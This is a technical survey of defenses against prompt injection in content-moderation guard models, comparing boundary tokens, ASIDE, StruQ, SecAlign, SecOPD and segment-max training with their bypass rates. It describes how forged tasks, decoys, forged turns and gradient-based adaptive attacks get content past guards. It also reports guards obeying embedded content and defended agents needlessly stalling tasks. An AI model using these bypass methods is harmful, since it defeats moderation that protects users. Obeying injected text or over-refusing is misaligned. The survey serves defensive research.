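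To test whether placement matters, Zhao and colleagues trained the same four tokens with only the first term of the loss, once in front of the input and once at the boundaries. On Llama-3.1-8B, moving the tokens to the boundaries cut the success rate from 23.1% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm and from 33.8% to 3.4% on SEP. Adding the second term lowered the SEP rate to 2.0%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of boundaries. Chen and colleagues put a single token in front of the input and got 0.5% on AlpacaFarm with the same model, so tokens in that position can work far better than they did in Zhao and colleagues' test. With five tokens, Chen and colleagues' rate on SEP averaged 2.8% but varied from 1.5% to 4.2% between training runs, a range that includes LTBD's 2.0%.

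Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defense and imitates the four delimiters. The success rate never exceeded 0.48%, or one of AlpacaFarm's 208 items. But this attacker used only five fixed patterns, all of which had appeared in training. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker has the model's weights and the trained vectors and uses gradients to optimize the attack. Against DefensiveTokens, simple attacks on AlpacaFarm had succeeded less than 5% of the time, but this one succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.2% with no defense. Zhao and colleagues report no such test, so we can't infer from LTBD's near-zero rates how well it would resist such an attack.

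They argue that imitations of boundary tokens fail because typed text doesn't have the tokens' learned vectors. This is true only if the tokenizer never converts a typed delimiter into the real token. Boundary tokens added to the vocabulary in the usual way have names, so operators would still need something like nameless tokenization.

Substitutes may be harder to find for trained tokens than for ordinary chat markers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values in a DefensiveToken's vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for a token in the original vocabulary. No ordinary token's vector is close to a DefensiveToken's, but nobody seems to have tested whether this stops a search like Zhan and colleagues'.

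A guard would also need different training labels. For an advert with an attack attached, y⁺ would correctly be the verdict 1. For the question about motion blur with an injected command attached, y⁺ would be 0, because the original question is harmless. A guard trained on y⁺ would learn to clear posts whose only violation is the injection.

### Marking every token by its source

With boundary tokens, the model still has to infer which side of the boundary a distant word is on. Changing each token's vector according to its source would attach this information to every word, as datamarking is meant to do in text. The serving software tracks which text came from the operator, so it can pass each token's source to the model separately, where the content cannot change it.

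*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) describes a method that adds a second vector to each token's usual one. There are four of these added vectors, one for each level of a hierarchy, and the model learns them along with its other weights during instruction tuning. If a token's usual vector is (3, 1, 2, 5) and the vector for untrusted data is (1, 0, −1, 2), the model receives their sum, (4, 1, 1, 7).

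*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation turns each successive pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). It is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use it.

ASIDE was tested on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with no attacks in the training data. It raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with a standard model that had special tokens around its instructions and data. The table gives average attack success rates on four tests with instructions injected into the data. The two StruQ tests are named after an earlier method that trains models to ignore such instructions.

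| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out of distribution | 45% | 36% |

Segment embeddings scored about the same as the standard model on these tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with both segment embeddings and ASIDE. In later layers, its accuracy remained highest with ASIDE but fell to roughly the standard model's level with segment embeddings, which may explain their similar scores. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the vectors of instructions instead of data, the ASIDE model carried out the injection almost twice as often, so the rotation causes at least some of the improvement.

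Yang and colleagues later tested three published checkpoints that differed only in their separation method. A forged system message succeeded 98.0% of the time on the standard model, 20.6% with segment embeddings and never with ASIDE. However, ASIDE's accuracy on harmless inputs was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the standard model. Zverev and colleagues had found little loss on their own benchmarks, but the new test used short classification and question-answering tasks, which are closer to a guard's work, so the 11.4-point loss is a concern.

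ASIDE suits guards in one respect, because it requires text to be labeled in advance as instruction or data, and a guard's software can always do this. But it also requires changes to the model and the serving software, so the guard's developer would have to build it in. None of these experiments tested it on a guard.

### The claim that separation is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no training can make an ordinary language model completely safe from prompt injection. They define safety through a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Let s be the trusted instructions, u and u′ two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task, and Y the model's output. The property requires that

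Π Y(s, u) = Π Y(s, u′)

where Π keeps only the part of the output that controls something, such as a refusal or permission to use a tool. For a guard, this is the verdict. An advert should get the same verdict in plain text and in base64, and with or without a string of meaningless characters at the end.

The argument has three premises:

1. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the decision.
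2. The model has to infer where text came from using internal representations, and those of trusted and untrusted text overlap.
3. A text has endlessly many equivalent encodings, and training covers only a finite number of them.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property for every input.

The premise that untrusted text enters the computation is true of a guard model, which has to read the content to judge it.

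The premise about overlap is less secure. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between their representations. TV is 0 if the representations are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so a distance of 0.8 means an error rate of at least 10%. The overlap is certain at the input of an ordinary model, where the word "spam" has the same vector in the policy and in a post. Pant and colleagues assume that it continues in deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its context.

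That assumption doesn't have to hold. If content can't write the boundary token, the sequence shows which side every token is on, and a model could in principle carry this information through its layers. Pant and colleagues support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, but these compared system prompts with chat messages by different authors, so they can't show whether the model would recognize the source if the same text appeared in both positions.

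The premise about encodings is true, but the proof's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Training on finitely many encodings doesn't guarantee the right decision on a new one, but that doesn't mean the decision must differ. A guard that flags everything is useless, yet it satisfies the property because it gives every encoding the same verdict. The argument does support the weaker claim that training and testing on examples can't certify a guard against every possible attack.

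Pant and colleagues write that their theorem doesn't apply to ASIDE because it gives instructions and data different vectors that content can't forge. ASIDE's rotation removes the overlap at the input. But their exemption covers only a label that no later layer can alter, and ASIDE fixes only the vectors that enter the first layer. What happens after that depends on training, and the attacks that still succeed show that the model doesn't always act on the difference.

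ASIDE still meets the theorem's other two premises, because the rotated content influences the decision and the model has trained on a finite number of encodings. Marking both the plain and the base64 version of an advert as coming from a forum member doesn't ensure that they get the same verdict. By the theorem's reasoning, its conclusion still applies to separate embeddings, even though they avoid the premise about overlap.

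Pant and colleagues also exempt systems that keep untrusted text away from the decision altogether, for example by having a separate program authorize an agent's tool calls. This can work for an agent because its permissions need not depend on a web page's content, but it can't work for a guard, whose verdict has to depend on the post it is judging.

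## Training guards to treat embedded instructions as evidence

A guard's verdict has to depend on the post, so its developers must decide how it should treat instructions it finds there. The guard can obey an embedded instruction, ignore it (return the verdict it would have returned without the instruction), or weigh it (judge the instruction under the policy along with the rest of the post).

### Obeying, ignoring and weighing

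Suppose the gaming forum's policy forbids spam and fraud, permits discussion of security, and doesn't mention attempts to influence moderation. The table shows how each response would work on three posts.

| Post | Obey | Ignore | Weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tutorial that quotes an injection | Returns whatever verdict the quotation asks for | Passes the tutorial without judging the quotation | Passes the tutorial because it quotes the injection to explain it |
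| Advert for stolen accounts that demands a "safe" verdict | Passes the advert | Flags the advert | Flags the advert and can count the demand as further evidence |
| Harmless bug report on a form full of labels | May answer the form's question instead of the operator's | Passes the form, perhaps without judging every field | Passes the form after judging every field |

A guard that ignores embedded instructions reaches the right verdict on all three posts, but fails when the posts change slightly. If an assistant summarizes the forum's threads and the policy bans live injections, the guard has to judge the injection itself. If a spammer puts an advert in the last field of the form, a guard that has learned to ignore such fields will miss it.

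Some guards obey content even when it contains no forged structure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a "helpful mode" failure, in which a guard responds to the content instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

Classifiers that look for injections also often flag harmless text that resembles one, a problem called over-defense. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes it as common and lists InjecGuard, a small detector designed to reduce it. The security tutorial is a hard case because the injection it quotes may match a real one word for word, and only the surrounding text shows that nobody is meant to follow it.

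### Who decides whether steering is a violation

A guard could reasonably treat an attempt to steer it as a violation in itself, since few people have an innocent reason to tell a moderation system what verdict to return. If the guard screens text for an assistant, the same instruction might also affect the assistant. But users also write "please don't delete this", joke about bots, and quote other people's posts to complain about them. A strict rule would punish some of them for harmless posts.

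Whether to exempt quoted injections is a choice about what a community permits, like whether to allow adverts, so the operator should make it. With some guards, the vendor has already made part of that choice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used two guards to look for injections among opinion texts. One was a version of Qwen3Guard with nine built-in categories, and the study counted the texts it assigned to "Jailbreak", the closest category. The other, gpt-oss-safeguard, was given a prompt written for the study, which asked whether a text contained an injection. An operator can revise that prompt to exempt quotations, but the vendor's training determines what a built-in category covers.

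If the policy doesn't mention steering, the safest default is probably to judge the rest of the post as usual and not let the instruction affect the verdict. An operator who wants to prohibit steering could define it as text that addresses the moderation system and requests or asserts a verdict on itself, with an exception for quoting or discussing such text. Having the guard report steering in a separate field would also help, because a moderator could then review a harmless question with a suspicious ending without the software having to block it.

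### How assistants learn to ignore instructions

Most training against injections has aimed to make models ignore them, including the instruction hierarchy's training on closed-domain tasks. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed sending an assistant its prompt and its data through separate channels. Their software marks the two parts with reserved tokens and deletes imitations of those tokens from the data. They then fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions, leaving half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added a second instruction to it, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

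On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, this training reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less. An attack that used the model's gradients was still effective, though its success rate fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral.

Sizhe Chen, StruQ's first author, also led its best-known successor. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ shows a model the right answer but never the wrong one. Each of their training examples has an attacked input *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ to the real instruction, and a rejected answer *y*₋ to the injected one. They minimized

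L = −log σ( β log [ π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*) ] − β log [ π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and σ and β are the same as in LTBD's loss. Like the second term there, this loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The success rate of the strongest attack they tested fell from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With StruQ, the rates were 27% and 45%.

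A guard would gain less from this change. An assistant can produce an enormous number of answers, so making the right one more likely may barely affect the wrong one. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier has so few possible answers that encouraging the right one is almost the same as discouraging the wrong one. If a guard can only answer 0 or 1, raising the probability of 1 from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the probability of 0 from 0.4 to 0.1.

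Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign also taught models a harmful shortcut. Its training always put the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction they saw, even when it came from the user. A Llama 70B model trained with SecAlign completed only 6.2% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 59.8% for the original model. The researchers fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the start of the data and using the model's own answers as training targets. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. In a separate test, a gradient-based attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

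### Current successors

Two methods from 2026 train a model on attacked inputs while a frozen copy of it, the teacher, works from the same input without the injection. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, have the model in training (the student) write an answer to the attacked input, and the teacher then scores every token of that answer. The feedback for token *z* is

A = log p(*z* | clean input, teacher) − log p(*z* | attacked input, student)

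where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. If an answer deals with the real task and then obeys the injection, the first part can receive good feedback and the second part bad. SecAlign can only prefer or reject an answer as a whole.

Peng and colleagues tested their method, SecOPD, on Qwen3.6-27B, training a separate attacker model against each defended version. With ten tries per item, the attackers succeeded on 9.0% of items against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. They warn that stronger attacks may break their model too. Feedback on individual tokens would make little difference to a guard that outputs a single token, but it could help one that writes an analysis first.

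*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring instructions can be the wrong goal even for an agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password, and the agent needs a verification code that its tools can retrieve. The original model finds the code and finishes the job. A model trained against injections stops and asks the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task alone.

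Their training therefore includes many tasks that an agent can finish only by following legitimate guidance in a tool's output. On AgentDojo, this training reduced the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, and lowered the model's task completion rate without attacks by only one percentage point. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the 1.0% is not comparable with SecOPD's 9.0% against a trained attacker.

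### Why a guard needs a different target

Dhouib and colleagues state their goal as an equation. If *c* is a clean input and *c̃* is the same input with an injection, they want

B(*c̃*, trained model) ≡ B(*c*, original model)

where B is the model's behavior and ≡ means that the user's task and the attacker's goal succeed equally often on both sides. This suits an agent, because the user never asked for the injected text. Applied to a guard's verdicts, it would mean that adding an injection to a post should never change the verdict. A spammer could then post a question about motion blur and put an advert inside the part that looks like an injection.

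Training on a clean input also requires knowing which part of the text is the injection. Researchers know because they inserted it. In a real post, the same person may have written every word, and any part may break the rules.

Learning to ignore instructions doesn't necessarily stop a model from understanding them. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands without carrying them out, their Meta-SecAlign model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. A guard built on such a model might therefore be able to weigh an injection when its policy requires it, although nobody seems to have tested this. But training the guard's verdicts directly on clean copies is dangerous because it teaches the guard that the added text doesn't matter.

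### Segment-max self-distillation

In October 2026, Kanwat proposed a target designed for guards. In segment-max self-distillation, a frozen copy of the original guard scores the whole content and each segment of it separately, and the guard in training learns to match the highest of these scores. In symbols,

target(*c*) = max( f₀(*c*), max over *s* in S(*c*) of f₀(*s*) )

where f₀ is the original guard's score for a text, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, and S(*c*) is the set of segments in content *c*. In an attacked training example, the segments are the original text and the decoy in the forged task. Clean content has no segments apart from itself, so its target is the original guard's score.

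The alternative, a clean-copy target, uses only the score of the original text before anyone added the forgery. The invented scores below compare the two targets for a guard whose output depends mostly on the last document in its input.

| | Harm first | Harm last |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Advert for stolen accounts: 0.95 | Question about motion blur: 0.02 |
| Decoy in the forged task | Question about motion blur: 0.02 | Advert for stolen accounts: 0.95 |
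| Original guard's score for the whole | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Clean-copy target | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Segment-max target | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both targets correct the mistake when the harm comes first. When the harm comes last, the original guard is already correct, though only because it grades the last document. In that case, the clean-copy target would train it to pass the advert.

The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which measures how far the guard's score *q* is from the target *t*:

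L = −[ *t* log *q* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *q*) ]

For the harm-first post, *t* is 0.95 and *q* starts at 0.03, so the loss is about 3.33. If training moves *q* to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.20, the lowest possible value for this target.

The whole content is scored because some harm exists only in combination. One sentence might name a member and another give an address, without either being a violation alone. The target reflects this kind of harm only if the original guard detects it, and Kanwat didn't test attacks that split harm across segments.

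This method doesn't make steering a violation. If a harmless question comes with a forged task and a harmless decoy, and the original guard gives both parts and the whole a low score, the training target is low too. The guard learns to judge everything in the post, but its standard of harm still comes from the original guard. An operator who wants to prohibit steering would need training examples that label it a violation, or a guard that can apply such a rule from its policy.

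### The training data

Kanwat began with 5,000 harmful and harmless texts. Each appears in training once unchanged and twice with an added decoy, nearly always a forged task. The training decoys come from one half of a prepared pool, and the main test uses the other half. The test also uses label formats, languages and numbers of forged tasks that never appear in training.

A guard trained only on these examples might learn to treat labels as a sign of harm, so Kanwat added 1,250 harmless texts built from nine templates, including FAQs, forms, chat logs and JSON. The training targets for these texts are the original guard's scores, so the new guard learns not to flag a post for its structure alone.

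The 500 harmless structured texts in the test set use the same nine templates with new text. They test cases similar to the bug report on the gaming forum, but not how the guard would handle an unfamiliar layout. They also don't seem to test cases like the security tutorial, which quotes a real attack.

The full training set has 16,250 examples. Training on it took about 17 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and updated only a small set of added weights. Kanwat limited training examples to 384 tokens, so long documents remain largely untested.

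### Results on Shieldstral

The table compares seven versions of the guard, with bypass rates measured on the held-out attacks. "Trailing harm" is a harmless text followed by a forged task with a harmful decoy, so flagging it is correct. Ranges come from two training runs.

| Version | Bypass rate | AUROC | Harmless OR-Bench-hard items flagged | Harmless structured texts flagged | Trailing harm flagged |
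|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 75.0% | 0.810 | 51.5% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Untrained boundary tokens | 76.8% | 0.827 | 52.8% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Pattern detector plus guard | 23.2% | 0.814 | 51.5% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Segment scan at run time | 23.4% | 0.810 | 51.5% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 0.802–0.803 | 52.0–54.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Segment-max training plus boundary tokens | 0.9% | 0.800 | 51.8% | 5.8% | 100% |
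| Clean-copy training | 2.1% | 0.817 | 50.8% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

Segment-max training stopped nearly all of the attacks, with or without boundary tokens. Kanwat also published a retrained version of the guard, and the same attacks got past it 0.95% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

The clean-copy results are the best evidence that guards shouldn't be trained to ignore embedded instructions. The clean-copy guard flagged only 0.8% of the texts with trailing harm, whereas the original guard flagged all of them. An evaluation that always put the harm first would have missed this failure, and the clean-copy guard's bypass rate, AUROC and over-refusal were about as good as the segment-max guard's. The segment-max guard still flagged 95.5% to 98.7% of trailing harm when tested with decoys it hadn't seen in training.

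The two baselines that need no training depend on recognizing labels. The run-time scan splits the content at the labels on the pattern detector's English list and uses the highest score. This applies the segment-max formula directly but needs an extra pass through the model for each segment. Like the detector, the scan failed mainly on labels in other languages. The trained guard doesn't need a list because it uses the segments only during training.

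Kanwat also tried ordinary adversarial training, using each example's correct label instead of the original guard's score. In an earlier round of tests, this lowered the bypass rate to about 1% and raised AUROC to between 0.921 and 0.925. Recall rose to about 84%, but the false-positive rate on an ordinary sample also rose, to between 12.6% and 14.9%. This version flagged only 8.0% to 8.6% of trailing harm, presumably because the labels described the original text and not the decoy. A future experiment could apply the maximum to the correct labels, so that an example counts as harmful if any segment does. That might combine the better recall with protection against trailing harm.

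Segment-max training can't improve recall in this way because it copies the original guard. Shieldstral flagged 47.1% of harmful items before training and 46.4% to 46.7% after. If 1,000 violating posts arrived, each with a forged task, the original guard would catch about 120 and the trained guard about 460. The trained guard would miss the other 540, mostly because it doesn't recognize them as harmful even without an attack.

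### How certain the small costs are

The measured drop in AUROC was at most 0.01, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger one. Kanwat ran a non-inferiority test, which sets a maximum acceptable loss in advance (0.01 for AUROC) and passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within it. For training with boundary tokens, the measured change was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to +0.021, so the test was inconclusive.

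The intervals for the other side effects are also wide. Recall changed by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −5.0 to +4.8. The flag rate on OR-Bench-hard rose by 0.25 points, with an interval from −6.6 to +7.1. The limit for both was two points. Narrowing the AUROC interval to within 0.01 of the estimate would take roughly ten times the 1,500 test items, and the result would still fail if the true loss is 0.01.

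Kanwat added the test with unseen decoys, and the two baselines without training, after seeing a first round of results. The earlier test had also shown a large drop, from 85.1% to between 1.2% and 2.0%, so adding them later probably didn't create the effect. However, the held-out attacks all put the forged task in the same place relative to the harmful text.

### Two other guards

Segment-max training reduced the bypass rate on Llama Guard 3 from 82.0% to 2.5%. On Qwen3Guard, the rate fell from 9.5% to zero, but most of these forgeries had failed on that guard even before the training. Both results come from the earlier test and a single training run.

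The drawback was much larger than with Shieldstral. The table shows how often each guard flagged harmless text that contained a forged task with a harmless decoy.

| Guard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.5% | 25.9% |

Neither guard's false-positive rate rose on ordinary harmless text or on harmless structured text. The training seems to have made both guards more likely to flag forged tasks in particular, and Kanwat doesn't know why.

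A guard that flags about a quarter of forged tasks doesn't enforce an operator's prohibition on steering, though the operator might welcome some of these flags. The operator also can't explain to a member why one post passed and a similar one didn't. Such a guard might also flag a security tutorial that reproduces a complete forged task. Operators who train either guard this way should test it on posts that quote attacks before deploying it.

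### What an adaptive attacker leaves of the defense

An attacker who could see the guard's score still got 47 of 50 harmful items past the trained guard, and 34 of 50 past the version with boundary tokens. The 95% intervals for these success rates are 84% to 98% and 54% to 79%, so the tokens probably help here, although each figure comes from one training run. Kanwat also tried another adaptive attack on 20 items, and all 20 got past the trained guard. Nobody ran that attack on the version with boundary tokens, so the 34 of 50 may understate how often an attacker could succeed against it.

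For 26 of the 47 items, the guard also missed the harm when the text around it was harmless and had no forged structure, so separating policy from content more sharply might not help with these. The original guard has this weakness too, and training only partly reduced it.

The defense held up much better against an attacker who tried a fixed list of 684 attacks on each item without adapting to the guard's scores. Only 4 of the 50 items got through. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, nearly all 50 would have gotten through. The guard's failures must therefore cluster on a few vulnerable items, and someone who keeps trying standard forgeries on the same post will usually fail.

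Operators should therefore avoid showing the guard's score to users. This helps less if the weights are public, because an attacker can run the same guard privately and read the scores. Training a private version would make this harder, but an attack developed on the public version might still work on it, and nobody has measured how often.

Segment-max training is still worthwhile because it stops most ready-made forgeries with little apparent downside on Shieldstral. But it doesn't make the guard safe to use as the only check before an irreversible action. Kanwat similarly advises operators to train the guard but never to act on its verdict alone.

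Training against an attacker that adapts might produce a better defense. OpenAI's IH-Challenge did this for an assistant, and SecOPD's results suggest that adaptive attacks on assistants can become much less successful. It is unclear whether either approach would work on a guard of about three billion parameters.

### Guards that explain their verdicts

A reasoning guard could describe the evidence, for example by writing that the last paragraph is addressed to the moderator and contains a request for approval. This might help the guard treat the paragraph as part of the post. Human reviewers could also check the description.

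Developers have built guards that write explanations, but for broader purposes. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard that returns a verdict, the categories violated, and a critique explaining the verdict under the policy. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct, concise answers. A guard trained with this kind of reward seems to earn nothing extra for naming a manipulation attempt unless doing so improves the verdict.

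There is also reason to doubt that the reasoning determines the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that training a model to give only the verdict worked as well as training the same model with the recipe for GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard. The reasoning model had effectively decided on a verdict before it began to reason, and its explanation justified that verdict. At a very low false-positive rate, a small verdict-only classifier also kept far more recall than the reasoning guard.

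If the same is true under attack, a guard might correctly describe an attempt to steer it and still return "safe". It is unclear whether anyone has trained a guard to name such attempts, or measured a benefit from doing so. A test should compare two guards trained on the same examples and verdicts, one of which also learns to name the attempt, and should measure their verdicts as well as their explanations.

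Current training for assistants discourages them from treating embedded instructions as evidence. Peng and colleagues taught their model to reason as though the injection were absent, so its written reasoning never mentions one. They acknowledge that this could interfere with detectors that look for attacks in the reasoning, and they leave models that reason openly about injections to future work. A guard trained with the same method might resist an embedded instruction, but its explanation would leave out the evidence a moderator needs.

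## What separation costs when operators write their own policies

The defenses described so far protect the policy from the content, and they rest on the assumption that the policy is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when one operator writes one policy by hand, but less certain when a company assembles policies from its customers' rules, quotes real posts in them as examples, or adds details about each user.

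### Why operators want policies at runtime

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) points out that no standard list of harms covers refunds. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds that text acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool could do serious damage on a mental health platform.

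Runtime policies are also easy to change. OpenAI suggests running a revised policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before launch to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples.

This flexibility can mean weaker performance even when nobody attacks the guard. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator whose rules rarely change may do better to train a classifier.

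Guards also have to learn to follow new policies. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that guards often learn to map surface patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their verdicts. It therefore trains its guard on the same content under different rules, with the correct answer recomputed each time. Calvi and colleagues generated similar pairs for Shieldstral. This raised its F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) from 61.1% to 84.4% on policies it had not seen.

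### How operators write them

OpenAI's guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens for a policy with the four recommended parts (instructions, definitions, criteria and examples). OpenAI bases this range on early testing and advises operators to experiment. The guard can still give reasonable answers with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may confuse it. OpenAI also tells operators to avoid words such as "usually", specify which rule takes precedence in a conflict, send ambiguous cases to a human, and state the output format twice.

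An operator can put several policies in one prompt, but this lowers accuracy by what OpenAI calls a small but meaningful amount. The operator can instead make a separate call for each policy. With four 500-token policies and a 30-token post, one combined call uses 2,030 input tokens and four separate calls use 2,120. With a 3,000-token document instead of the post, the totals are 5,000 and 14,000. Separate calls also require a reasoning guard to write four analyses.

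A guard model's accuracy depends on the kind of rule as well as the length of the policy. Hoover and colleagues tested their DynaGuard models on policies of up to 91 rules. The largest model handled long policies, but it got 53.4% of cases wrong when a rule required counting and 60.7% when rules had several clauses. An operator who wants to limit links per post would do better to count them with ordinary software.

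OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six policies as a starting point for operators, on topics such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Two outside organizations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, contributed to them. The policy on dangerous challenges permits a question about where to buy a common allergy medicine, but prohibits the same question if the user wants the medicine for a viral challenge. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt, translate and extend the policies.

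### Who may write policy

At least four parties can have a say in what a guard enforces:

- The model vendor trains the guard and may fix part of its prompt, such as Shieldstral's system message or Llama Guard's categories.
- The platform runs the guard for several operators and may add rules that apply to all of them.
- The operator writes the policy for its own product.
- The operator's customer may want rules too. If the operator hosts thousands of gaming forums, each forum's owner is a customer.

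gpt-oss-safeguard's role training provides for two of these parties, with the platform's rules in the system message and the operator's in the developer message. The user message holds the content, so the customer has no level. The operator can put the customer's rules in the developer message, where they have the operator's authority, or in the user message, where they have no more authority than a stranger's post. Here an extra level in the hierarchy would help.

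Every measure in this field assigns trust by position. A nonce fence, a message role or a boundary token marks where the content is, and the guard should treat everything outside it as the operator's own words. These measures therefore protect the policy slot only if everything the software puts there is trustworthy. Kanwat similarly suggests that defenses may need to cover the fields that hold the policy as well as the content slot.

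### Policies built from customers' text

Suppose the forum host lets each owner type house rules into a settings page, and the host's software pastes them into the policy. An owner who sells stolen accounts could add a rule that permits such sales. An honest owner could do similar damage by copying in a rule that a member proposed. The forgery defenses can't stop either rule, because the harmful text is already on the trusted side of the boundary.

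The safest arrangement is probably to let owners choose from a list of options, such as whether to allow adverts, and have the software insert wording that the host wrote. But owners then can't make rules the host didn't anticipate.

If owners need free text, the host can run the guard twice, once with only the host's policy and once with only the owner's, and block a post if either run flags it. A malicious owner can make the second run return 0 for everything but can't affect the first, so owners can only add to the host's restrictions. The second run doubles the number of calls, and the combined false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two runs' rates.

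Human review is another option. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes software that drafts policies from a company's design documents and code for security engineers to approve, reject or edit. In the study, the engineers asked for small changes to both drafts. Reviewers also have to look for missing rules, because the best extraction model found only 53.3% of the security requirements for a human resources application and 19.4% for a security operations center. This much work may be acceptable for one internal policy, but probably not for thousands of forums.

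### Examples that quote violating posts

OpenAI recommends including four to six short examples in each policy. Real posts are an obvious source, but they may contain embedded instructions. When an operator pastes such a post into the policy, the instruction has the policy's authority even though a stranger wrote it.

Sometimes the operator has to quote an attack in the policy itself. Groq hosts gpt-oss-safeguard, and its guide *Content Moderation* includes a sample policy for detecting prompt injections. The policy goes in the system message and quotes two injections, labeled as violations. The labels probably make it clear that these are examples, but Groq reports no test of whether the examples influence the guard's other verdicts.

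Labeled examples also look like completed grading tasks, each with some content and an answer. This could make a guard model more likely to treat a forged task in a post as part of the policy. Nobody seems to have compared bypass rates with and without examples.

Operators can reduce the first risk by inventing examples instead of copying them, and by describing an injection when they don't need to quote it. Invented examples are somewhat less realistic, since they may miss the spelling tricks that real spammers use. If a quotation includes chat markers, the tokenizer should treat them as ordinary text in the policy too, as nameless tokenization already does.

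If the software uses spotlighting to encode the content in base64 but leaves the policy's examples plain, the examples no longer look like what the guard will judge. Encoding them too would make the policy longer and harder to read. No one has measured how either choice affects a guard.

### Facts that are neither policy nor content

OpenAI's sample spam policy defines unsolicited promotion as promotion "without user request or relationship", and bulk messaging as sending similar messages repeatedly. A guard can't check either from a single post, because it also needs information on whether the sender and recipient have been in contact and how often the sender has posted the same text. The teen policies similarly depend on who will see the content.

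Such facts are neither rules nor the text being judged. If the software puts them in the content slot, a spammer can type a false version next to the real one. Forged approvals of this kind got some phishing emails past the commercial judge JEV. If the software puts the facts in the policy slot, it has to make sure outsiders didn't write them. An account's age is safe because the software calculates it, but a display name or profile text could contain an instruction.

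A reasonable rule is to put software-generated numbers and fixed options in a trusted message, under a heading that identifies them as facts, and to leave anything a user typed in the content slot. The operator can then write the policy so that the guard relies only on the trusted version. This requires the operator to sort every field by whether it came from the software or a user, and its effect on bypass rates is unmeasured.

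Earlier messages in a conversation belong with the content because outsiders wrote them, even though the guard may need them to understand a reply. The policy must also specify which messages to judge. Kanwat notes that the templates of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard limit the judgment to the last user turn. A forged final turn can therefore make these guards judge the wrong turn, even if they follow their instructions correctly.

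### Templates with the content pasted inside

OpenAI's guide recommends separate messages for policy and content, but its sample policy template ends with a slot for the content and then a request for the answer. Groq's sample code has the same inconsistency. Its system message ends with an unfilled placeholder for the user's input, while the actual input is in the user message.

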